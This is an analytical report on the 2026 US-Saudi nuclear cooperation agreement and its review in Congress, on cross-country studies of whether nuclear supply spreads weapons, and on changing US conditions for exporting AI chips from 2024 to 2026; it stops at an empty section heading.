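The Additional Protocol had firmer legal backing. Before Congress can review a nuclear cooperation agreement, the president must submit a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement explaining how the agreement meets the requirements of section 123. In December 2019 Congress restricted this step through section 1264 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2020. According to the Arms Control Association, the section bars the president from submitting the statement for a state that has not implemented an Additional Protocol. The president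 can still proceed after sending Congress a report that justifies doing without the Protocol.

The Trump administration sent that report in November 2025, eight months before the signing. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2026), the report argued that American industry's central role in the Saudi programme, together with bilateral or three-way safeguards involving the IAEA, would provide sufficient verification. The verification would apply only at "locations at which sensitive cooperation would occur" between the two countries.

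Section 1264 made the administration explain itself in advance and gave opponents early warning. But Congress didn't have to approve the report, so the section could not stop a president who was willing to submit one. As a senator, Marco Rubio wrote a stronger bill with Edward Markey that would have required both the Protocol and the renunciation in any Saudi agreement, but it did not pass. In 2026 Rubio, by then secretary of state, co-signed the memorandum recommending an agreement that included neither.

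### The review in Congress

The administration submitted the agreement on 24 August 2026. Congress then had 90 days of continuous session to review it, a period that ran into December because longer recesses are not counted. An agreement that meets all the criteria of section 123 takes effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. India's agreement needed an affirmative vote because India did not have comprehensive safeguards, but Saudi Arabia has them, so its agreement could take effect without a vote.

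In September, House Democrats proposed a bill to strike down the deal, according to ABC News' *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution of disapproval on 15 October. In early December, Merkley said he had secured a Senate vote but the House would not have time to hold one, according to Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). He accused the administration of timing the submission around the recesses to avoid votes. Republicans controlled both chambers until January 2027, and most Republican senators were expected to support the deal.

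As of early December 2026, the agreement was not in force and the Senate had not voted. Jewish Insider reported that the review would end on 13 December, and WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reported that the deal could take effect after 14 December. The two governments would then still have to exchange letters to bring it into force. Trump has insisted that the deal will not be final until Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The nuclear agreement contains no such condition, and Saudi Arabia has long said that it would join the accords only if Israel accepted a clear path to Palestinian statehood.

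The argument in Congress may continue after the deadline. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) notes that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and could make implementation difficult. The Arms Control Association cites as a precedent the American agreement with China, for which Congress required certification that China was meeting certain non-proliferation conditions before export licences could be issued.

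### The administration's case

Rubio argues that the agreement keeps Saudi Arabia from building its nuclear programme with China or Russia. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presents it as the basis for a partnership worth billions of dollars over several decades. An administration official told the Associated Press, whose report WPXI carried, that the text contains every non-proliferation term the Atomic Energy Act requires. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said the inspection provisions are satisfactory even without the Protocol.

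This case is strongest when the alternative is no American agreement. Saudi Arabia could then buy a Russian or Chinese reactor with comprehensive safeguards alone, and the IAEA would have only the short-notice access those safeguards provide. Any site covered by an American agreement would be an improvement on that. The war with Iran may strengthen the argument. Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins 'Plan C' for nonproliferation* says that Iran attacked virtually every country in the region in 2026 and that many of them will probably find a nuclear deterrent appealing. A government that fears the spread of nuclear weapons might prefer a Saudi programme with American staff to one without.

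The commercial argument is less certain. The Bush administration made a similar prediction about India, and the Arms Control Association notes that no American company has sold a reactor there since 2008. If Saudi Arabia eventually makes its own fuel, American companies would also lose some of the fuel contracts that make reactor sales profitable.

### The critics' case

Critics point out that the agreement gives inspectors much weaker rights than the UAE's does. Their most specific complaint is about undeclared sites. The administration's own assessment statement mentions reports of a Saudi plant, built with Chinese help, to turn ore into yellowcake, and of an undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah. Saudi Arabia denied the first report and declined to comment on the second. Mining and milling that Saudi Arabia carries out alone would apparently stay outside the bilateral arrangement. The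 extra inspection rights would therefore apply where Americans are already working but not at the sites that have raised questions, which would remain under the weaker rules.

The critics also worry about precedent, because the United States had required the Protocol in every agreement it signed from 2009 to September 2025. Markey told reporters that Iran, the UAE, Egypt and Turkey would "accept nothing less" than Saudi Arabia's terms. This is a prediction, and neither he nor the Arms Control Association cites an Emirati request. But Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the UAE has the clause to support such a request, and also mentions Washington's decision to open the door to enrichment in South Korea. Iran has no such clause, but it has long refused restrictions that other states without nuclear weapons do not face. The United States wants Iran to accept both the Protocol and a long halt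 to enrichment.

The United States would also have trouble reconciling a Saudi enrichment plant with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 guidelines, which require a buyer of enrichment technology to have the Protocol in force. It might be able to rely on the exception for "appropriate safeguards agreements" made with the IAEA, since the Board would have to approve the Saudi arrangement. But the guidelines also ask for effective export controls, and the assessment statement acknowledges that Saudi Arabia lacks comprehensive ones.

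The critics have good reasons to doubt that Russia or China would supply Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology. Neither has done so, both belong to the group, and Rosatom prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their whole working life, which gives it a reason to discourage Saudi fuel-making. But Russia and China have built reactors in states without the Protocol, so a Saudi threat to buy reactors from them was credible.

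### Proposals between approval and rejection

Several proposals would keep the agreement but tighten it. Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) argues for approval with measures to lower the risk. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, wants extensive verification at all possible Saudi nuclear sites and a regional fuel cycle that several Gulf states would share, according to EFI Foundation's *Moniz in The Economist Assessing U.S-Saudi Nuclear Deal*. The verification would fill the main gap that the critics identify. The shared fuel cycle would give Saudi Arabia a part in making fuel without a national plant, but the participating states would have to agree to depend on one another.

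Merkley and Markey, who would prefer to block the deal, have also asked the administration to promise in writing that it will not transfer enrichment technology after the study without a second review and vote in Congress. The administration had not agreed by early December. The request is modest but would matter because the enrichment decision is the main thing the United States still has to bargain with. The United States could refuse consent until Saudi Arabia brought the Protocol into force. The Carnegie Endowment expects that the details of any enrichment project would take a long time to work out and bring additional requirements, so there would be time to ask for the Protocol. However, if the reported ten-year provision is real, Saudi Arabia could also wait.

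### What other sellers did to the price of access

Competition probably explains part of the difference between the two agreements. Saudi Arabia could buy a reactor from Russia or China without accepting the Additional Protocol, and the United States dropped that requirement. In its place, the kingdom accepted short-notice inspections at sites that Americans would help build. Even with this competition, Saudi Arabia accepted more inspection than the NPT requires and agreed to get American consent before enriching uranium.

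The explanation is weaker for enrichment, because no rival was offering the technology. Saudi Arabia had other possible reactor suppliers, and it seems to have used that leverage to win a concession on enrichment, by making its reactor order and the wider relationship depend on a path to it.

Arms Control Today's *Saudi Arabia Aiming for Complete Nuclear Fuel Cycle* described Chinese, French, Russian and South Korean companies already competing for the reactors while the United States was still demanding both conditions. Earlier administrations faced much the same competition and let the talks stall, but the second Trump administration wanted the sale and the partnership enough to drop the conditions. Saudi Arabia did not need a reactor urgently, so it could wait for a seller with different priorities.

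The UAE had alternatives too, including a French bid, yet it conceded more. It wanted reactors soon and had already decided that it did not need enrichment, so it lost little by accepting American terms. If it now asks for equal terms, it will already have four reactors running and fuel contracts in several countries, and the United States will have less to withhold than it did in 2009.

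## What cross-country studies found about nuclear supply, inspection and weapons

Members of Congress disagree about whether an American nuclear sale would bring Saudi Arabia closer to a bomb or keep it under inspection. One country's history is not enough to answer that kind of question, so political scientists have compared nearly every country over several decades. They still disagree about whether civil nuclear help spreads weapons, largely because they count different things as help.

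The studies usually use the country-year as their unit, so Sweden in 1960 and Sweden in 1961 are separate observations. For each, researchers record whether the country had received nuclear help and whether it then began a weapons programme or acquired a weapon. They check whether either outcome was more common after help, allowing for other differences such as wealth and hostile neighbours.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) counted nuclear cooperation agreements. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) counted help with the most dangerous nuclear technologies, and *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) counted power reactors.

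| Study | What counts as supply | Data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | A bilateral agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation | More than 2,000 agreements, 1950–2000 | Starting a weapons programme, and acquiring a weapon |
| Kroenig | Help with bomb design, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant | 12 recipients among 156 countries, 1945–2000 | Acquiring a weapon |
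| Miller | A power reactor in operation or under construction | 6,198 country-years, 1954–2000, for starting a programme | Starting a weapons programme, and acquiring a weapon |

Few countries have acquired nuclear weapons, which limits all three studies. Kroenig counts nine between 1945 and 2000, so reclassifying one or two can change a result.

### The selection problem

States choose whether to buy nuclear technology and whether to accept inspection. Those that accept may differ from those that refuse in how much they want a bomb, so comparing the two groups can badly mislead about the effect of inspection.

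Suppose that, of 100 states, 80 have never wanted nuclear weapons and 20 want them. All 80 accept inspection, since they have nothing to hide, and so do 5 of the 20. Forty percent of the states that want weapons get them, whether or not they accept inspection.

| Invented example | States | Wanted weapons | Got weapons | Share that got weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted inspection | 85 | 5 | 2 | 2.4% |
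| Refused inspection | 15 | 15 | 6 | 40% |

The inspected states look 17 times safer, although inspection had no effect. Comparing only the 20 states that wanted weapons shows this, because the rate is 40% among both the inspected states (2 of 5) and the uninspected ones (6 of 15). But researchers can make that comparison only if they know which states wanted weapons, and governments that want them usually hide it.

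Selection can also make supply look dangerous when it is harmless. Suppose that 15 of the 20 states that wanted weapons bought foreign reactors, for the training and as cover for a weapons program, and that 20 of the other 80 states did too. If 40% of the states that wanted weapons got them, with or without foreign reactors, and no other state did, then 6 of the 35 buyers (17%) would end up with weapons, against 2 of the 65 other states (3%).

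### Agreements on civil cooperation

Fuhrmann's conclusion is the most worrying for anyone hoping to trade technology for inspection. According to the abstract of *Spreading Temptation*, countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. He found this even for help that most people consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. Many of these exports came with inspection, so if he is right, inspection did not make them safe.

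The main weakness of counting signed agreements as civil help is that they may lead to very little. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements related to nuclear power but had not begun building a power reactor by 2003. They include Ireland, Luxembourg and New Zealand, as well as five countries that sought nuclear weapons according to the list Miller uses: Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Fuhrmann's data treat those five as recipients of civil help, while Miller's treat them as having no nuclear energy programme, which probably explains part of the disagreement between the two.

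It also leaves open whether the cooperation agreement or the wish for a weapon came first. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign cooperation agreements, since they bring training and contacts. In that case the agreement would be an early sign of the weapons programme rather than a cause. Fuhrmann's finding about security threats fits either account, because a threatened state has more reason to want both civil help and a weapon.

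Four scholars responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal, and he replied, in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Kroenig's approach differs greatly from Fuhrmann's, because Kroenig excludes scientific exchanges, help with uranium mining, and research and power reactors from his data. He considers them less relevant to a weapons programme.

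Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the effects of the IAEA's technical aid in 2014. According to Miller's summary, they found that states receiving aid on the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. This result is awkward for the IAEA, which also runs the inspections, but the selection problem is severe here as well. States request this aid, and a government considering a bomb has an extra reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle.

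### Help with enrichment, reprocessing and bomb design

Kroenig's result is larger and easier to explain. Sensitive nuclear help gives a state working designs and engineers who can train its staff to use them. It also saves money and shortens the time in which other governments can intervene. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they were helping with was fully operational. Israel had only a small research reactor in 1958, but after several years of French help it assembled its first weapon in 1967.

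To measure the effect, Kroenig estimated the *hazard*, which is the risk that a state without nuclear weapons acquires them in a given year. He used a standard tool called the Cox proportional-hazards model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk at time t, each x is a characteristic of the state, and each b is its estimated weight. For a characteristic that a state either has or lacks, having it multiplies the risk by exp(b). With wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government in the model, the weight for sensitive help was 2.093. Since exp(2.093) is about 8.1, a state that had received such help had roughly eight times the risk of a similar state that had not. Kroenig reports this as an increase of 711%.

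The estimate is imprecise, as its standard error of 0.641 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3 to 28 times the risk. Only three of the nine countries that acquired weapons (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. Domestic industry mattered even more, since states above an industrial threshold had about 31 times the risk of those below it.

Kroenig addresses the selection problem in two ways. He repeats the analysis on only the 18 countries that had a weapons programme, which is close to the comparison the invented example calls for. The effect falls to about 4.4 times the risk, with an interval from barely above 1 to about 17. He also matches each country-year after sensitive help with the most similar one without it. Before matching, a long-running rivalry was present in 76% of the country-years with help and 27% of the others. After matching, the figures were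 77% and 74%, and the estimated effect of help rose to more than 1,200%.

Matching accounts only for differences that researchers have measured. Two countries with the same income and the same kind of rival may have leaders with very different plans, and a supplier that knows those plans may choose its partner based on them. Kroenig's finding is still the most convincing of the three because this kind of help directly removes an obstacle to making a bomb.

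His measure doesn't distinguish inspected exports from uninspected ones. It counts Brazil's safeguarded imports from West Germany the same as French help with Israel's reprocessing plant at Dimona. The study therefore can't show whether safeguards made sensitive exports less dangerous.

### Power reactors

Miller asked whether building or operating nuclear power reactors leads to weapons. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries were operating or building power reactors and never pursued nuclear weapons. Argentina was the only country already operating a power reactor when it began to pursue nuclear weapons, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb.

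The annual figures depend on what counts as an energy programme. Countries with a reactor in operation started a weapons programme in 0.17% of country-years, against 0.25% for countries without one. If reactors under construction also count, the comparison reverses, to 0.51% for countries with a reactor and 0.20% for those without. The second comparison is based on only four new weapons programmes in 780 country-years against eleven in 5,418, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

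Miller then ran nine statistical models, using three measures of an energy programme and three sets of control variables. In seven, states with reactors were if anything less likely to start a weapons programme, and none gave an effect that he could distinguish from zero. With the broader measure and controls for wealth and industry, an energy programme raised the estimated odds of starting a weapons programme by 40%, while industrial capacity multiplied them by more than seven.

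He acknowledges that the tests have limited statistical power because weapons programmes and energy programmes are both rare. The tests could therefore have missed a real effect of moderate size, but they make it unlikely that the link is as strong as many analysts had assumed.

There is even less evidence on whether an energy programme helps states that try to build weapons succeed. Since 1954, four of the nine that had an energy programme succeeded (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), as did three of the eight without one. North Korea is hard to classify because of the power reactor left unfinished under the Agreed Framework. Miller counts it among the states without an energy programme. Moving it to the other group would raise the success rate for states with a programme from 44% to 50% and lower the rate for those without one from 37.5% to about 29%. Other researchers' lists of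 weapons programmes show no clear advantage for states with reactors.

### Detection and the cost of sanctions

Miller needs to explain why the skills and plutonium that reactors provide don't lead to more weapons. His first explanation is that an energy programme attracts attention. It involves foreign companies and large visible sites, and usually safeguards. He tested this with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. His percentages correspond to these counts:

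| Country assessed | Progress underestimated | Correct | Progress overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operating or under construction (27 assessments) | 4 | 10 | 13 |
| No power reactor (33 assessments) | 17 | 11 | 5 |

The analysts were right about equally often in both groups, at 37% and 33%. A reactor made them more suspicious but not noticeably more accurate. For a government trying to stop the spread of weapons, a false alarm is usually preferable to missing a programme, though the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that false alarms can do great harm. The sample contains only documents that the United States chose to declassify. These documents record the judgements of intelligence agencies, not IAEA inspectors.

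Miller also found that, among countries seeking weapons, those with an energy programme were more than three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year as those without one (29% of country-years against 8.9%). He writes that such sanctions have not been very effective at ending weapons programmes, but can delay them until the government changes or the country's security improves.

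His second explanation is that sanctions hurt more when a country depends on imported fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common kind. In Japan, the nuclear industry became a lobby against weapons. After North Korea's 2006 test, industry officials opposed even considering a Japanese bomb, partly because doing so might disrupt their plans for reprocessing. Japan also had American protection and a public hostile to nuclear weapons, so the industry's influence is hard to separate from these other factors.

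Miller calls Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan easy cases for his argument, because all four were allies or friends of the United States and had other reasons to listen to it. The pressure was weaker in the four countries that built weapons alongside an energy programme. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions, and it waived sanctions on India and Pakistan when it put other priorities first. South African leaders believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if they gave up the bomb.

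Miller also considers whether selection biases his results. If the United States had kept reactors away from the most dangerous countries, energy programmes would look safer than they are. He finds two clear attempts to do so, against Libya and Iran, both of which had already begun weapons programmes. Only the attempt against Libya succeeded. Countries that build reactors may also want weapons less to begin with, for reasons his controls miss. He finds little evidence for this but accepts that he can't rule it out.

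### Suppliers' motives and competition

Suppliers also choose their customers, which is another source of selection. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* found that the supplier's strategic position best predicts sensitive nuclear help. Such help was more likely when the supplier and buyer shared an enemy, and when the supplier was less exposed to pressure from a superpower. It was less likely when the supplier was much more powerful than the buyer.

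Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary civil cooperation. Governments mostly helped allies, democracies and the enemies of their enemies, and he found very little evidence that concern about the spread of weapons guided their choices. Having an enemy gives a state a reason to want a bomb and its friends a reason to help it, so some of the apparent effect of nuclear help may come from having enemies. Both authors include measures of rivalry or threat in their studies of weapons, but these measures are crude.

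In his doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann found no significant support for the idea that oil producers were more likely to receive nuclear help, though Saudi Arabia and the UAE might suggest that oil money attracts suppliers.

Miller cites work by Eliza Gheorghe, and by Sungyeol Choi and Il Soon Hwang, which argues that competition between suppliers can start a race to the bottom in export standards. He also cites both works as evidence that the NPT and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which suppliers founded partly to contain this risk, have largely contained it. The suppliers' long dispute over comprehensive safeguards supports both points, because Argentina exploited their differences in 1979 and the 1992 rule later removed many of those differences.

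Miller concluded that the United States should try to regain its share of the reactor market, because supplying a country gives leverage over it. In 2017 only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide were export sales by American vendors. He also argued that the United States should stop demanding that buyers renounce enrichment and reprocessing, because buyers could avoid the demand by going to Russia and Washington had quieter ways to discourage them from building such plants.

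A reply in *The US Role in Global Nuclear Energy Market*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, questions whether a larger American share of the market would raise standards. It argues that Russia and China have their own reasons to prevent accidents and the spread of weapons, and have joined most of the same agreements. This argument is fair for the basic rules, which all the main sellers accept, but less persuasive for anything beyond them, since Russia rejects making the Additional Protocol compulsory and China has kept selling reactors to Pakistan.

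### Whether supply drew states into inspection

Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Miller all measured weapons outcomes, so their studies do not directly estimate how many states accepted inspection because of supply. Estimating that number would require comparing states that were offered supply on condition of inspection with similar states that received no such offer. Counting inspected customers would overstate the number, because many of them would have accepted inspection anyway, like the 80 states in the invented example.

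The case evidence in Miller's article is more helpful, and Sweden is the clearest example. Its energy programme, begun in the late 1940s, was meant to allow plutonium production for weapons as a by-product. But its reactors used American heavy water, and using them for military purposes would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that light-water reactors were the better financial choice. Those reactors needed enriched fuel from the United States, which came with American safeguards and inspections. The United States kept the price of enriched uranium low partly to encourage countries to choose these reactors.

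Sweden accepted inspections because the technology that came with them was better value than its own alternative, which would have needed a reprocessing plant with no civilian justification until about 1975. Sweden had other reasons for giving up the weapons option, but the case shows a supplier bringing a buyer under inspection through price as well as by refusing to sell.

American officials had hoped for such an effect. In 1957 a National Security Council report predicted that the country's lead in civil nuclear technology would "enhance general acceptance of effective safeguards". This prediction is compatible with Fuhrmann's finding about motives, because a government can choose its customers for strategic reasons and still require inspection of what it sells them. But the effect seems to have limits, since most states adopted the Additional Protocol when no general export rule required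 it.

### Whether inspected supply slowed weapons programmes

The three studies compare states that received supply with states that did not. None compares inspected with uninspected supply, so they provide only indirect evidence on this question.

Kroenig found that sensitive help can speed up a weapons programme considerably. China tested a bomb in 1964, six years after Soviet help with enrichment and reprocessing began. Miller found no detectable increase in proliferation risk from power reactors, which usually come under safeguards. Inspection may explain some of this contrast, but the two kinds of supply would differ even without inspection, because a reactor alone yields no separated plutonium. The available data are not enough to separate these explanations.

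If nuclear supply under inspection did slow weapons programmes, it probably did so mainly through the threat of a cutoff. When Taiwanese officials discussed American demands in 1977, most said that Taiwan had to accept them because it expected nuclear plants to provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Such a threat has a stronger effect than inspection alone could, but only if the supplier is willing to stop deliveries and the buyer cannot easily replace them.

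Miller's near-zero estimate also leaves out countries that acquired the means to make weapons material but did not acquire weapons. Data he cites from Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach list 21 countries that developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had nuclear energy programmes. Miller answers that a country with only the capability cannot start a nuclear war. But such a country could build a bomb sooner if it later decided to.

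Buying American reactors under the Saudi agreement would put the country in the group that Miller found no measurably more dangerous than other states. If the joint study led to American help with an enrichment plant that could make weapons-grade uranium, Saudi Arabia would also join the group that Kroenig found to have several times the usual risk. His data cannot show how much inspecting the plant, or keeping Saudi staff out of it, would lower that risk.

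## United States conditions on AI chip exports, 2024–2026

The United States has attached conditions to AI chip exports for less than three years, compared with the fifty years of cases available to political scientists who study nuclear supply. It has rewritten those conditions so often that few buyers have been subject to one version for long. The conditions build on slightly older export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that BIS, the Commerce Department's export office, has been tightening limits on advanced chips for China since October 2022. A year later, BIS extended the licence requirement to countries through which chips might reach China, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The two Gulf states then needed American permission to buy, so Washington could ask for something in return.

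### Microsoft's assurances from G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. American officials distrusted G42's ties to Chinese suppliers, and the company had agreed to remove its Huawei equipment. Microsoft and G42 signed an assurance agreement, drawn up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments, that committed G42 to security rules and to checks on its customers. In exchange G42 would get Microsoft's cloud services and, if BIS granted the export licences, data centres with advanced American chips.

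If G42 broke its contract with Microsoft, Microsoft could seek penalties through arbitration in London. The US government had no claim under the contract, though it could refuse the next export licence.

Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42, the firm it was checking, which gave it a reason to overlook small breaches. But its future export licences depended on Washington's trust, and a company that runs the servers can see far more of how customers use them than a visiting official can. The terms for Canada's CIRUS reactor also came from the supplying company, but the foreign ministry learned of them too late. In 2024, the US and UAE governments knew the terms before the chips shipped.

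### Pre-approved data centres

BIS (2024) expanded its Validated End-User programme, an existing scheme for trusted foreign buyers, to cover data centres from 2 October 2024. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that once a data centre had met strict requirements, American exporters could ship to it under a general authorisation instead of applying for individual licences. The requirements included high standards of physical and computer security. Under the programme's existing rules, applicants also had to accept on-site reviews by American officials.

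This condition came closer to nuclear safeguards than any other chip condition in the period, because the buyer had to open its premises before delivery. There is little sign that any buyer did so. Neither A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) nor National Law Review (2026) mentioned an approved data centre that would lose its status when BIS abolished the scheme in November 2026.

BIS probably put applicants off by rewriting the scheme within four months and announcing four months later that it would not enforce the new version. The lack of any benefit probably also deterred buyers in countries such as Malaysia, who did not need a licence at the time and so had no use for pre-approval.

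### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips everywhere in the world, and for the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed AI models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) sets out how buyers would have fared:

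- Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive chips without applying for a licence.
- Many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, while the most sensitive destinations could expect refusal.
- A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year outside the licensing system, or about 1,700 H100s.
- A "universal" validated end user from the United States or a partner country could build data centres almost anywhere, but had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in those countries.
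- A "national" validated end user could build at specified locations up to a specified scale.

The standard cap was about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, and a government could double it by agreeing to security terms with Washington. This was a bargain between governments, much like a 123 agreement. But the rule exempted only eighteen countries from the cap, leaving out friendly ones such as Poland and Switzerland, and both American partners and chip companies protested.

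Nobody had to comply with the rule, because two days before the compliance deadline, on 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), the worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations, but BIS enforced it only for the countries that had needed licences before January 2025. The episode therefore does not show whether governments would have traded security commitments for a higher cap.

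### The Gulf deals and payment by investment

On the day his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia to begin a tour of the Gulf. Humain, a new Saudi state-backed AI company, announced that it would buy an initial 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership and a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The licences took longer, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain.

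As part of the exchange, the UAE reaffirmed a commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). BIS then made the arrangement more permanent with *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July. BIS (2026) summarises it as giving the Emirati government and approved companies licence-free access to advanced chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout".

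Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI are approved to receive chips in the UAE with no stated end date. G42 and its cloud company Core42 are approved only until 6 April 2027, unless they become American companies first. Anyone else can ask to join the approved list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

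Under the rule, chips for a company headquartered in China still need a licence, as do chips for training AI models on such a company's behalf if the models will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. But Covington describes no right of inspection in the rule. BIS justified the change by citing the military partnership with the UAE and the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion.

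In 2009 the UAE accepted the Additional Protocol for its reactors. For chips it offered money and alliance instead, and the United States accepted. The April 2027 deadline gives BIS some continuing leverage over G42, since the company will want more chips after that date. If G42 became American, it would come directly under US law, which might be more effective than occasional inspection visits. But the most reliable way for a foreign buyer to meet the condition would then be to become American.

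### The draft rule of early 2026

Before the UAE rule appeared, the Commerce Department had drafted a replacement for the Diffusion Rule that would have applied to buyers generally and sorted them by the size of their installations.

| Size of installation | Main condition in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300 chips | A simple review |
| Up to 100,000 | Government assurances |
| Around 200,000 | Site visits |
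| Above that | Commitments by the host government, and investment in the United States |

On Nvidia's published figures, the GB300 rates roughly 60,000 TPP, nearly four times as much as the H100. The first tier would therefore have allowed a buyer the equivalent of about 3,750 H100s after a simple review, and the second would have allowed up to about 375,000 based on assurances alone. American officials would have visited only a few of the largest projects in the world.

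The draft still had a sensible structure. Its requirements increased with the stakes and applied before delivery, when the supplier has the most bargaining power. However, its top tier combined security commitments from the host government with investment in American data centres. The commitments can reduce the risk that chips are diverted, but the investment provides no information about how chips are used abroad. A rich buyer might prefer to invest more in the hope of facing lighter security requirements.

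The department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026. As a result, buyers outside the Gulf remained in the same situation as in May 2025 for another eight months.

### The rule in force since November 2026

BIS released the next rule within days of the resignation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, over his ties to an associate at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed said it took its export control obligations "extremely seriously". BIS issued the 132-page text as an interim final rule, which allowed it to skip the usual notice and comment period (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule took effect on 19 November.

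The rule addresses a gap between buying chips and renting them. A Chinese company could not import an H100, but it could rent time on one in Malaysia over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces BIS's acceptance of this practice to a January 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not an export. BIS (2026) now says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its limits on shipments.

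Its main provisions are these:

- *Remote access.* Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it gives, or will give, companies from listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The list covers Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- *Five more countries.* Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert them. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.
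- *The UAE.* Buyers outside the approved list still need a licence, a requirement carried over from July, and BIS will presume approval.
- *Customer records.* Exporters must obtain information on how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly.
- *Existing contracts.* A data centre that already supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from the listed countries has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
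- *Programmes removed.* BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and ended the Validated End-User authorisation for data centres. The general version of that programme survives.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that the licensing threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. An operator in Johor, Malaysia, that rented 700 H100s (11.2 million TPP) to one Chinese company would be below the threshold. If a linked data centre then rented another 100 to a different Chinese company, the total would reach 12.8 million TPP and the operator would need a licence. BIS counts data centres as linked when they share work as a single pool, even if their only connection is digital. Two hundred newer chips rated at 60,000 TPP each would reach the threshold.

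WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, because the Diffusion Rule had allowed more than twice as much computing power without a licence. The Diffusion Rule's figure limited what any single buyer could import in a year, whereas the present one limits the total a data centre can rent to Chinese and other listed companies. The comparison still shows that BIS has become much stricter about small quantities.

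The licence requirement also applies after the chips are delivered. If an operator that bought its chips lawfully for local customers later rents them to Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs permission, even if the operator had no part in the original import. American-owned data centres are not exempt from this part of the rule. The requirement also covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains or supplies models for a Chinese company, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The only notable exception is for systems that do nothing but rank or suggest products and content, such as those used by online shops.

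### Doubts about the rule's legal basis

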